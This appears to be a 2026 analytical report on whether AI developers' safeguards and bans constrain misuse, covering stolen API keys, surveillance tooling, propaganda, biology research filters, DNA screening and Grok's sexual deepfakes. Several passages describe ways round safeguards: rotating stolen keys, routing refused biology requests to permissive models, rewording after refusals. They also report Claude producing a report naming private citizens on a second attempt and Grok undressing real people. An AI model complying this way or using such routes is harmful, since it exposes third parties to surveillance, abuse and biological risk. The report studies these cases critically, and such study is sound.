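|---|---|---|
| Russian-speaking espionage operator | More than 20, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe | Mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components; over 300,000 identity records from a North African government agency |
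| Suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters | No total published | More than a terabyte from one technology provider; data belonging to about 200 clients of another firm |
| Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | About 50 | Student data from an education company; citizen records from a Southeast Asian government agency |
| One French-speaking hacktivist | 42 | Internal access to at least 14; an estimated 12 to 26 gigabytes of databases |

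The hacktivist, someone who hacks for political reasons, attacked European political parties, media and think tanks in the spring of 2026. The month-long campaign ran entirely on stolen API keys, which are codes that let software use a model and bill the customer for it. The hacktivist collected keys that customers had accidentally left exposed and switched between them, so the malicious requests mixed with the owners' normal ones. Some of the stolen data went into a hidden website where visitors could search by name for people connected with a political movement. Disabling the keys could stop further attacks, but it couldn't recover the stolen data.

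According to Anthropic, criminals can sell stolen keys or use them to run attacks at an innocent customer's expense and under that customer's name. Affiliates of ShinyHunters used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Another group, which had previously attacked hotel-booking and financial platforms, stole AI vendors' production keys and tried unsuccessfully to reach an unreleased Claude model.

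Thieves sell keys and logged-in sessions to brokers, who pass them on to unauthorised resellers, and the resellers replace each key when it stops working. Anthropic says that all the stolen keys came from customers and that attackers did not get into its own systems. This limits what the company can do alone, because customers have to keep their own keys safe.

An attacker who can buy stolen keys can get around a ban for roughly the price of another key. Identity checks don't help much either, because the key's rightful owner has already passed them. Anthropic can still look for unusual behaviour, but disabling a stolen key may also interrupt the customer's legitimate work.

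Buyers of stolen AI access run some risk. One Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group advertised cheap access to Claude, secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model, and installed software that stole their real Anthropic logins for resale. Uren described how police takedowns of criminal software services had already made sellers warier of their buyers. Buyers of stolen AI access also have good reason to distrust sellers, which adds some difficulty that no safeguard imposes directly.

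### A surveillance system that outlived the ban

Someone who needs a model only to build a tool can keep using the finished tool after losing the account. A single subscriber, probably a consultant in Bamako working with Mali's state intelligence service, had Claude write most of the software for Lakana 360. According to Anthropic, the system monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks. It can produce an intelligence file on any phone number, and the consultant had the check for a court order removed from that function.

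Anthropic banned the consultant, but Lakana 360 kept running. It writes the files using AI models installed on the intelligence service's computers, so it didn't need a connection to Claude after development. Anthropic assessed that the ban disrupted the consultant's engineering work but had no effect on the finished system.

A weapons group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for a rocket, test-fired the rocket, and within hours asked Claude why the test had apparently failed. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests, but not all. By the time Anthropic banned the group, its members already had a simulation toolkit that worked offline.

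Offices that use a model for their daily work are more exposed to account bans. Several Chinese security bodies had Claude summarise news and social media posts about dissidents, religious leaders and minorities, in some cases every day. Losing an account interrupts this work immediately, although a determined office could replace the account or use a domestic model. A ban also does nothing until someone notices the misuse, and Anthropic admits that its safeguards were uneven here. In one case Claude refused to write a report on people the authorities wanted to keep under control, but when the user asked again, it produced guidance naming ten private citizens. In another case it complied over many sessions without any intervention.

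The states involved could mostly have done this work without Claude, at greater expense. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Axios that AI was making surveillance cheaper and more efficient but was not changing whom governments target (The Next Web, *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, 2026). Under the definition used earlier, raising a state's costs still counts as constraining it. But a police force that already employs analysts can afford the extra expense far more easily than a lone fraudster could.

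### Propaganda that few people saw

Countering influence operations looks like the clearest success in the September report. Anthropic described nine operations and rated most of them on the Breakout Scale, which runs from Category One to Category Six. Category One is for content that stays within one community on one platform. Seven of the nine fell into the lowest three categories. Most of the content drew little or no genuine response, and Anthropic says it stopped several operations before they built an audience.

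The timing of the largest fake-news network raises doubts about how much the ban contributed to its failure. A French advertising agency used Claude to run about 70 invented news sites with matching accounts on X, and more than 250 other accounts posted comments to promote them. The agency registered the sites in mid-2025, and by September they were publishing coordinated articles. Anthropic's report covers only disruptions from December onwards, so the network had about three months or more to find readers. It published at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages, but hardly anyone responded. The ban may have prevented later growth, but it doesn't explain the lack of response before then.

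Operations that already had an audience did better, because a model makes propaganda easier to write but someone still has to distribute it. A Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic used Claude to produce pro-Russian material for a radio station in the capital, which broadcast it every day. Anthropic put this operation in Category Four and also found Claude's text on Russian state outlets, which had existing audiences.

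Refusals had some effect even where they didn't stop an operation. In the Central African case, the operator wanted to name real people as militants so that the security forces would target them. Claude refused, and the operator used claims from anonymous sources instead. The propaganda continued, but in a form that was probably less dangerous to those individuals. In Malaysia, by contrast, the people behind a platform for manipulating elections negotiated milder wording after each refusal and kept building much the same platform.

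### No known attacks with Fable and Mythos

All the hacking cases in the September report involved Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, its more capable and better-guarded models. Taken at face value, this is the report's best evidence that strong safeguards constrain real attackers.

Limited availability explains a good part of this. Anthropic does not offer Mythos to the general public, so most criminals had no ordinary way to use it. Fable 5 came out in June 2026, and US government restrictions interrupted access that same month, so it was available for at most three of the nine months the report covers. Investigations also take time, and some misuse from the summer may not have come to light by September.

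The safeguards may have deterred people, since an attacker who expects Fable to refuse a request or draw attention to it has good reason not to try. Still, at least one group with bad intentions reached these models, because the report mentions a single case of someone using one for unauthorised distillation.

Attackers may just as plausibly have moved from Anthropic's stronger models to its weaker ones. Opus 4.5 was good enough to break into 14 companies, so an ordinary criminal had no pressing need for anything stronger. Fable may even switch them automatically. According to flyingpenguin's blog post *Mythos Buster*, it passes requests it won't handle to Opus 4.8, and Anthropic describes a similar switch to a less capable model for biology questions. If blocked hacking requests go the same way, an attacker who started with Fable could be counted as an Opus user. In one of the report's biology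 cases, the classifiers on the stronger models left a researcher able to use only the weakest ones.

Finally, Anthropic may have missed some cases, because a malicious request is hard to spot on any model when it is sent with a stolen API key or as a harmless-looking fragment of a larger job.

The company could narrow this down by publishing how many malicious requests Fable blocked and what those users did next. Few attempts would suggest deterrence or lack of interest, while many attempts followed by similar work on Opus would suggest that attackers moved to Opus because they were blocked. Until then, Fable's limited availability and the ease of using Opus seem enough to explain most of the result, though deterrence may also have contributed. Moving attackers to a weaker model still helps when they could do much more damage with the stronger one, but it probably helps very little against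 the routine break-ins that make up most of these cases.

### The account that OpenAI banned before Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, killed two family members at home, then five children and a teacher at a local school, before committing suicide, according to the German broadcaster DW. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported about 25 injured.

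OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account the previous June. The company's fullest statement on the ban is a letter of 26 February 2026 from Ann O'Leary, its vice-president for global policy, to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon. According to the letter, an automated system detected the account, and human reviewers then considered whether it broke the usage policy and whether to tell the police. They banned the account without telling the police, because they saw no "credible and imminent planning".

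OpenAI confirmed to Canadian media that its staff had discussed going to the police, according to CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026). The Wall Street Journal had reported that the posts included scenarios of gun violence, according to insauga's *OpenAI safety reps summoned to Ottawa after B.C. shooting incident, minister says* (2026). The law firm Edelson says on its page *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* that roughly a dozen employees reviewed the account, and that some wanted to contact the police but leadership decided against it. Edelson is campaigning for OpenAI to disclose more, so its claims call for some caution.

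The ban also failed to keep the shooter off ChatGPT. OpenAI runs a system that looks for banned users who open new accounts, but O'Leary wrote that the company discovered a second account only after the police had publicly named the shooter. It then gave that account to the police. O'Leary's letter doesn't date the second account or describe its contents, so it is unclear whether finding it earlier would have produced a stronger warning.

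OpenAI contacted the police about the first account after the shooting, though the provincial government said this took some time. SeekYourSounds, a Canadian news site, reported that OpenAI did not mention the account at a previously arranged meeting with provincial officials the day after the attack. OpenAI asked for a police contact the following day.

By then OpenAI had been loosening its criteria for several months. Its reviewers no longer require a user to discuss a target, a method and a time, and O'Leary wrote that under the new rules the company would have reported the account. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised for not alerting the police. Osman (2026) reported in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* that Solomon asked OpenAI in March to review every message it had flagged in the past year. Altman told him that such reviews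 were already under way.

This doesn't mean OpenAI should report everyone whose messages look alarming. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, many of whom write fiction, vent anger or describe frightening thoughts, and almost none of them will shoot anyone. OpenAI has said an unexpected visit from the police can cause distress. The Canadian law professor Michael Geist, in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (2026), argued that the companies should be more open about how they handle such cases, instead of simply sending more names to the police. Nobody can know whether a report in June 2025 would have prevented the attack eight months later, but it would have given the police a chance to investigate.

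A ban by itself does very little to prevent this kind of violence. The shooter didn't need ChatGPT to carry out the attack. OpenAI had a possible warning, but its usage policy could help protect people only if someone outside the company heard about that warning.

### What a ban achieves

Banning an account stops the work going on in it, which can matter during an attack. The offender then has to find another way in, which is often easy. One man in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to mass-produce false political news. The operator of a platform that resold Claude to biology researchers was back within days of a set of bans. Anthropic expects such returns and tries to recognise people by the way they work, since names and email addresses are easy to change.

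The records that Anthropic and OpenAI keep are a more durable gain. People who run secret operations on a hosted model give the developer their plans, working files and often their identities. Iranian propagandists used VPNs and foreign phone numbers to conceal themselves, but told Claude their institutions and job titles. Anthropic also linked a platform for profiling people in Iran and the Gulf to a commercial surveillance vendor, and its findings matched what journalists had published about the vendor in 2023. No developer would have seen any of this if the offenders had run an open-weight model on their own computers.

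Sharing that information makes it harder for offenders to move to another company's service. Anthropic found a Kenyan network of fake political posts because OpenAI had passed on a tip about a repeat offender. In another case, a Chinese app studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake personas on dating apps, and models from other companies to handle pictures and short replies. The personas talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. Anthropic told the other companies what it had found. If only one company had banned the studio, the others would have kept supplying their parts of the fraud.

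These accounts are biased because a company can describe only the misuse it caught. It also chooses which cases to publish, and Anthropic says its September examples are the most notable cases, not typical ones. The reports therefore can't show what share of attackers a company detects, or how long a typical attacker operates before being banned. The companies' admissions of failure are more convincing than their claims of success, since Anthropic had little to gain from revealing that Lakana 360 was still running.

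Talos, the threat research group of the technology company Cisco, collected chat logs that hackers had accidentally exposed. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), the logs show people of all skill levels using mostly closed models and easily getting around the safeguards. A blog post by the vendor Hyrax (2026) describes an exception, summarising an investigation by Unit 42, the research group of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, into two automated hacking campaigns. OpenAI confirmed to Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused requests from an account that probably belonged to the attacker. However, the attacker had set up four AI coding tools, and the campaigns went ahead until the targets' own security settings stopped them.

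The logs in Cisco Talos's *Keep going bro, you've got this* can't show how many criminals have already switched from hosted models, where companies can monitor and ban them, to open-weight models they can download. Talos explains that the logs came from programs such as Claude Code, Codex and Gemini, which mostly run hosted models. Hackers who use only open-weight models through other software would rarely appear in them, so the logs may make hosted models look more popular with criminals than they are.

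## Biological research that Anthropic blocked

Biological weapons are one of the main reasons safety frameworks exist, and developers have worried mostly about amateurs making them. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to the models they released in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices. But the people in the five biology cases in Anthropic's September report were working scientists, some with state funding. Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm.

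### Five layers of protection

For biology, developers remove dangerous training data and also use refusals, filters, monitoring and vetted access. The evidence is much better for some of these safeguards than for others.

Removing dangerous material from a model's training data makes it harder to extract with a jailbreak. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites new research in which this approach produced strong safeguards, but warns that the experiments are expensive, error-prone and slow. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a digest of monthly research, reports that removing individual words or parts of words works better than discarding whole documents. This precision matters in biology, where a useful paper on vaccines may contain a few dangerous passages.

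Refusals look like a weaker safeguard. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting dual-use information from hosted models despite the safeguards. The models dated from 2025 or earlier, and only 11% of participants used Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had released under stricter protections. The result therefore probably reflects older refusals more than current filters.

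The evidence is strongest for filters. The UK AI Security Institute and FAR.AI both found that biology safeguards took more effort to defeat than those in other subjects, and filters account for much of the difference. *AI Safety at the Frontier* describes newer systems that combine classifiers with probes (simple detectors that read a model's internal activity), make fewer errors, and cost much less to run.

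Monitoring can find people a filter has only slowed down, as long as the developer keeps records. Some business customers use Claude under agreements that Anthropic retains none of their data, which leaves its investigators little to examine. Vetted access is so far supported more by argument than by evidence. Anthropic believes trusted access programmes are the only safe way to offer its most advanced biological capabilities, because a filter can't detect a scientist's intent.

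### The grant application and the bird flu study

In May 2026, Anthropic's biology filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to alter the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, in ways that could help it spread and evade the immune system. This is called gain-of-function research, and it can lead to better vaccines but can also make a virus more dangerous. The applicants seemed to be civilians but planned to do the work at a military research institute.

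The filter blocked every exchange about the application. Anthropic investigated anyway and traced the request to a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. The platform's developer knew that these customers disliked Claude's refusals, and used a competitor's model for requests Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the networks that disguised the users' location, and informed governments and the other AI companies affected.

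The operator returned within days. The developer then changed the platform to send biology requests to more permissive models, and ran a test that failed if any prohibited request reached Claude. Claude wrote much of the code, which the developer presented as a fix for excessive refusals. The chikungunya research also continued, and Claude helped edit the results. The researchers now described their changes to the virus mostly as losses of function.

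This is a very direct form of displacement. The filter blocked each request, but the researchers could get an answer from another company's model almost immediately. How much the filter hindered them depends on the quality of those answers, which Anthropic could not see.

A bird flu researcher outside the United States probably lost more. Bird flu has killed about half of the people with confirmed infections, but it doesn't yet spread efficiently from person to person. The researcher was studying how the virus adapts to mammals and exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. The researcher used only Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of Anthropic's weakest models, because the filters on the stronger ones blocked this kind of work.

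Anthropic estimates that Claude gave mainly clerical help with data analysis and planning, far less than a stronger model could have given. If that is right, the filter constrained the researcher even though the research went on. This case is the best example among the five of a safeguard reducing the help an expert received. But the estimate covers only Claude, and the researcher may have used other companies' models at the same time.

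### Three projects that the filters let through

The filters did little to hinder the other projects. In one, a customer of an access reseller had Opus 5 draft a complete grant application in about an hour, from the central hypothesis to the statistical plan. The application was about how poxviruses, the family that includes smallpox and mpox, evade the immune system. The applicant proposed to weaken a virus by deleting a gene, but someone who wanted to preserve or strengthen the gene's effect could use the same knowledge.

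Another researcher compiled an atlas of venom components and built software to optimise them. The stated aim was to find new painkillers and antidepressants, but some of the components act on targets involved in paralysis. In the last case, a researcher redesigned toxins on a computer for a national research programme and wrote quarterly progress reports with Claude. The researcher told Claude to keep the descriptions of a bacterial toxin and some viral proteins vague, which could indicate a concealed weapons project or ordinary secrecy about unpublished work.

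Anthropic says its filter let the venom and toxin work through by design. The company built the filter to keep novices away from known biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe, and the people doing this work were professionals studying new compounds. When Anthropic released its older models, it had evidence that they couldn't meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, so it saw less need to restrict such users. It no longer has that assurance, and it launched Fable 5 with filters that cover a much wider range of dual-use biology.

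In the venom and toxin cases, Anthropic closed the accounts because the researchers were using Claude from countries it doesn't serve. A scientist doing the same work in a supported country would not have broken that rule and might still be using Claude for it.

### Whether the cases show safeguards working

David Stiefel, who directs biology programmes at the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security nonprofit, thinks the risks of AI misuse remain manageable because companies, researchers and governments are investing in safeguards. In NTI's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter*, Stiefel found it encouraging that Anthropic had detected and disrupted attempts to misuse AI and learned from them, and welcomed real evidence in a debate that often consists of competing assumptions.

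Stiefel is right that Anthropic learned something valuable, since few outsiders would otherwise have known that a group of virologists had a platform built around Claude's refusals. But "disrupted" overstates what happened in the chikungunya case, because the operator returned within days and the research continued.

As with the hacking cases, the published examples can't show how much Anthropic missed. Anthropic once reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found roughly 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. This suggests that scientists in countries where Claude isn't supported use it fairly routinely, and there may be more among the users whose data Anthropic doesn't keep.

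Outsiders can't check the account either. In *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks*, Combs quotes an X user who complained that Anthropic keeps making claims nobody can verify. The company withheld the names of the countries and institutions, partly because identifying scientists who may have done nothing wrong could endanger them.

Some of the work Anthropic stopped may have been useful. The venom researcher was looking for medicines, and studies of how a virus becomes dangerous can help others recognise a natural outbreak early. A trusted access programme would solve this problem for many scientists, but probably not for these five, since Anthropic doesn't serve their countries. Fable 5's broader filters also affect researchers in supported countries until they obtain vetted access.

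Losing access to Claude is also unlikely to stop scientists like these, though it may slow them down. They had training and institutional support, and the bird flu researcher's group probably had samples of the virus.

### How much a model helps a novice

A safeguard against amateurs prevents harm only to the extent that the model would have helped them cause it. The best laboratory evidence on how much models help novices comes from a randomised trial that the research organisation Active Site ran from June to August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how 153 people with minimal lab experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. Earlier hands-on studies had been short or had involved ten people or fewer.

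The participants worked alone on five tasks that model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had to handle small amounts of liquid, grow cells, assemble DNA, produce a virus and measure genetic material. The organisers gave them goals but no instructions. Half could use only the internet, while the other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

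| Result | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew cells successfully, counting only regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% |

Of these differences, only the last was statistically significant. Too few people finished the core tasks for the trial to have detected a moderate effect. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that the models made people about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical one, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also tended to get further through each task. Both groups still named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

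One explanation is that lab work depends on tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn at the bench and can't easily get from text. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a later analysis of the chat logs and notebooks for the DNA task, suggests that bad advice also played a part. Of the 77 people with access to models, 60 got as far as requesting materials. The original analysis found that 56 of them had requested the right ones, yet only 12 people completed the task, so clumsy lab work looked like the main obstacle.

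The notebooks showed otherwise. In their last attempts, 27 of the 60 had used the wrong materials and another four the wrong method. Only 29 could have succeeded, and 12 (41%) did. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the mid-2025 models had made several consequential mistakes that 2026 models don't make. Newer models might therefore help novices more, but many of those who used the wrong materials or method might have failed at the lab work anyway. Only another trial with people can settle whether newer models help more.

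Models already help much more with work on a computer. Zhang and colleagues gave 57 biology novices problems from eight sets of tests, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four sets that had an expert comparison. The models often did better alone than novices using them, so the novices weren't getting all the help the models could provide.

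The larger a model's uplift, the more a safeguard can achieve. Suppose a safeguard removes all of a model's help and people have no other model to use. If the model made novices 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the safeguard would cut the number who succeed by about 29%. If the uplift were fivefold, it would cut the number by 80%. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would double if a future trial found fivefold uplift. The predicted rise is less than fivefold, presumably because novices account for only part of the risk.

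Some novices could succeed even without the models' help. Five people in the trial completed the core tasks with only the internet. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic lab skills, and that inexperience therefore offers little protection. The trial partly supports them, although its participants had a stocked laboratory and half came from biological fields. A lone amateur would also have to find equipment and materials without arousing suspicion.

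The trials tested novices, the group developers had in mind when they built the original filters, while all five of Anthropic's cases involved trained scientists. One argument in *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, is that novices are the wrong group to study because models will give experts dangerous help sooner. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends starting to design trials of experts now, even though they will be harder to run. It also urges companies to build safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them. Waiting would be risky because Active Site's results appeared about six months after its trial ended, and developers had released new models by then.

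### Screening DNA orders

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, considers protections outside AI companies an important complement to the companies' own safeguards. Screening DNA orders is one such protection. Many laboratories buy custom-made DNA from specialised suppliers. Suppliers that screen compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is.

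Someone who switches to a less guarded AI model may still need DNA, so suppliers' screening remains an obstacle. But a customer whom one supplier turns away can try another, as with AI services, and suppliers have mostly screened voluntarily.

The United States began to change this on 5 November 2026. Under a new national policy, scientists with federal funding must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from approved suppliers, which have to verify their customers and screen their orders. The government will phase in the rules over 340 days, until October 2027, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the journal *Science*. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but was unsure whether the standards agency NIST would get enough money to oversee it.

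The policy doesn't cover privately funded customers, such as an amateur working alone. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology hopes suppliers will now screen everyone's orders anyway. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sees more promise in action by Congress, which could extend the requirement using existing legislative text.

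The policy also applies only to new benchtop machines. Manufacturers may offer to buy back or exchange old ones, but they don't have to. Older machines will become less useful over time, but until then people can use them to get around the rule, much as thieves could still target older cars after Britain's steering-lock law.

American rules can't bind foreign suppliers directly, but *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that foreign companies could adopt screening to keep their access to the American market. The United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand are pursuing their own initiatives. Hopkins also notes that suppliers support making screening a legal requirement. This makes commercial sense, since a company that screens alone bears the expense and may lose customers to rivals that don't.

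In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Horvitz (2026) tested four programs that screen DNA orders for dangerous sequences. The test used short pieces of DNA for proteins that AI had redesigned to differ from known dangerous ones. Two programs, recently updated to deal with AI designs, detected the pieces reliably. The other two improved after a further upgrade. Horvitz still sees an urgent need for new approaches because AI design tools will keep improving.

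That test covered only the software, and a supplier's staff still have to decide what to do when a program flags an order. Test purchases check the whole process, including whether anyone looks into the customer. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, want 90% of suppliers to identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests by 2030, and more than 80% to screen both orders and customers. They also want suppliers and governments to disclose little enough that a malicious buyer can't work out which supplier is the weakest. AI companies can't hide which of them is weakest, because anyone can try several chatbots in an afternoon.

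Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University considers screening necessary but points out that scientists can alter DNA without ordering a whole sequence. She would put more money into vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help against natural outbreaks. Screening would probably have made little difference to the bird flu researcher, whose group seems to have already had the virus.

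## Sexual deepfakes made with Grok

Unlike the few highly trained scientists in Anthropic's biology cases, the many people who used Grok to undress strangers in photos around New Year 2026 needed no skill. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI), has a public account on Musk's social network, X. A user could reply to someone's photo and ask Grok to put the person in a bikini, and Grok would post the altered picture in the same thread.

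Making a sexual deepfake, a fake sexual image of a real person, used to take four steps, according to Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou's *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026): find a tool, upload a photo of the target, generate the image in private and publish it somewhere else. Grok combined all four in one public post. It was also free up to a daily limit, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026).

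Other popular image tools had at least basic protections. The Centre for Information Resilience's *Grok'd* notes that ChatGPT filtered unsafe prompts before generating an image, and that Google's Nano Banana prohibited sexually explicit content and watermarked its pictures. Abuse of both tools was far less visible, partly because ChatGPT normally shows its results only to the person who asked.

### Three million images in eleven days

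A missing safeguard let Grok undress people in images, but it took publicity from xAI's owner, Elon Musk, to set off the surge in its use. The news site 404 Media had reported the problem in May 2025, in an article cited by *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), which maps the tools used to make such images. xAI introduced new image-editing features in December, and on the 31st Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images from then until 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days.

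Conger and colleagues used one AI model to find women and another to find sexual content in 525,000 of the images, and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of the 4.4 million images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit, took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok made between 29 December and 8 January. It classed 12,995 of them (65%) as sexualised, which implies about three million in total, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The sample included 101 sexualised images of children, which scales up to about 23,000.

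Sampling error would shift the estimate of three million by only about 1% either way. The estimate for children is less certain because it rests on 101 images, which are consistent with a total of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) refers to "at least 23,000" images of child sexual abuse, but the evidence doesn't support that figure as a minimum.

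The definition matters more than the sampling. CCDH counted anyone in underwear or swimwear and did not assess whether the people shown had consented, as Particle's *Estimate Puts Grok's Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* points out. Musk's own bikini picture would presumably have counted. Even a large correction would leave a huge number compared with the 43,000 videos that MrDeepFakes, one of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes, hosted at its peak in 2023.

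### What changed after the restrictions

On 8 January, X limited image generation through Grok's account to paying subscribers. On 14 January, it announced that no one, including subscribers, could use the account to edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, according to ForkLog's *xAI Restricts Explicit Image Generation on X via Grok*. TechSpot reported that X also blocked such images altogether in places where they are illegal, including the UK.

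The nonprofit AI Forensics measured Grok's output on X before and after. Its first report, *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), covers the last week of December, and *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) updates it to mid-January.

| Who counted | Period | What they counted | Share of Grok's images on X |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | 25 December–1 January | People in minimal attire | 53% |
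| CCDH | 29 December–8 January | Sexualised images of anyone | 65% |
| Conger and colleagues | 1–7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
| AI Forensics | 13–14 January | People in minimal attire | Under 10% |
| Fontana and colleagues | 19 February–27 March | Sexualised edits of real people that a user explicitly requested | About 3% |

Only the two AI Forensics figures are comparable, and they show that the sexualised share of Grok's images fell at least fivefold. Conger and colleagues also found that Grok made far fewer images of any kind after 8 January, so the number of sexualised images must have fallen even more than the share did.

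Most of this happened before X announced the second restriction. Either the subscription requirement was responsible for much of it, or X had started blocking requests before it said so. A subscription costs money and ties the account to a means of payment, which may deter someone who was only joining in a craze. Lefkowitz, whose audit of 43 incidents Fontana and colleagues cite, criticized the requirement, arguing that X was making money from the feature without dealing with the risk.

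Fontana and colleagues provide the best count of the abuse that remained after the restrictions. They examined about 50,000 conversations in which Grok had made an image, taken from a roughly random sample of public conversations. An AI model flagged 2,643 of these, and a person confirmed 1,526 as abusive. The researchers could no longer retrieve the images from another 1,436 conversations, perhaps because X or the users had deleted them. Even if all of those had been abusive, the share would be below 6%. But the researchers have no figures from before the restrictions, so they can't say whether abuse fell.

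The 1,526 cases came from 839 users. Of these, 170 made more than half of the requests, and nine made a fifth. The restrictions can't account for all of this concentration, because the Centre for Information Resilience had already found prolific posters behind a substantial part of the abuse on 7 January. They may have added to it by removing casual users and leaving a committed core, as the cost model would predict.

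Users also changed what they asked for. After the second restriction, Grok mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. In Fontana and colleagues' sample, only 5% of the abusive conversations involved swapping clothes for swimwear, while 54% involved a sexualised outfit, such as a bunny suit. Other users asked Grok to open a shirt or make a dress transparent. Many of these requests look harmless on their own, so a filter would have to check the photo, the request and the finished picture together.

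### Where else users could go

The January restrictions applied to Grok's account on X but not to its separate app and website, which were the easiest alternative. AI Forensics found that people could make far more explicit images there than on X. *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that AI Forensics also examined 2,000 user conversations on 19 January, and that most showed nudity or sexual activity.

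Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) describes a test in which nine of the agency's reporters gave the chatbot photos of themselves in ordinary clothes and asked it to undress them or put them in provocative poses. According to the news site dev.ua, Grok complied with 45 of the 55 requests they made from 14 to 16 January. In 17 of those cases, a reporter had told it that the picture would be used to humiliate the person in it.

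Victims benefit somewhat when users move from X to the app, because Grok no longer publishes the picture in front of the victims' followers. But users can still post the picture themselves, and outsiders can no longer see what they ask Grok to make. The Centre for Information Resilience found full or partial location data for 20 of the worst repeat offenders, which it could do only because they had made their requests in public.

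People could also use "nudify" websites and apps, which are built to undress people in photos. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) cite prices as low as $0.06 per image in *From Celebrities to Anyone*. They weren't hard to find either. Marsh, in *Sexualized images on X*, quotes a post asking readers whether they had ever wanted to see a neighbour without clothes.

The most determined users run open-weight image models on their own computers. Cui and colleagues studied a board on the anonymous forum 4chan where people ask for sexual deepfakes and volunteers make them, so the person asking needs neither skill nor equipment. Between 27 January and 8 March they found 24,105 fake images and videos. The related open-weight model families SDXL and Stable Diffusion accounted for 42% of the images whose origin the researchers could trace, and the open-weight model Wan for 67% of the videos. The researchers saw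 only a few cases of people bypassing the restrictions on general-purpose services.

These figures rule out a mass migration from Grok to the board, but they begin two weeks after X's second restriction, so they can't show whether a smaller number of users moved. The board produced about 590 items a day, while CCDH's estimate for Grok works out at more than 270,000 a day. If 1% of Grok's output had moved to 4chan, it would have been more than four times the board's entire output. Some users may have gone to nudify services or Grok's app, but nobody has published a count for those.

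### What happened when a deepfake site closed

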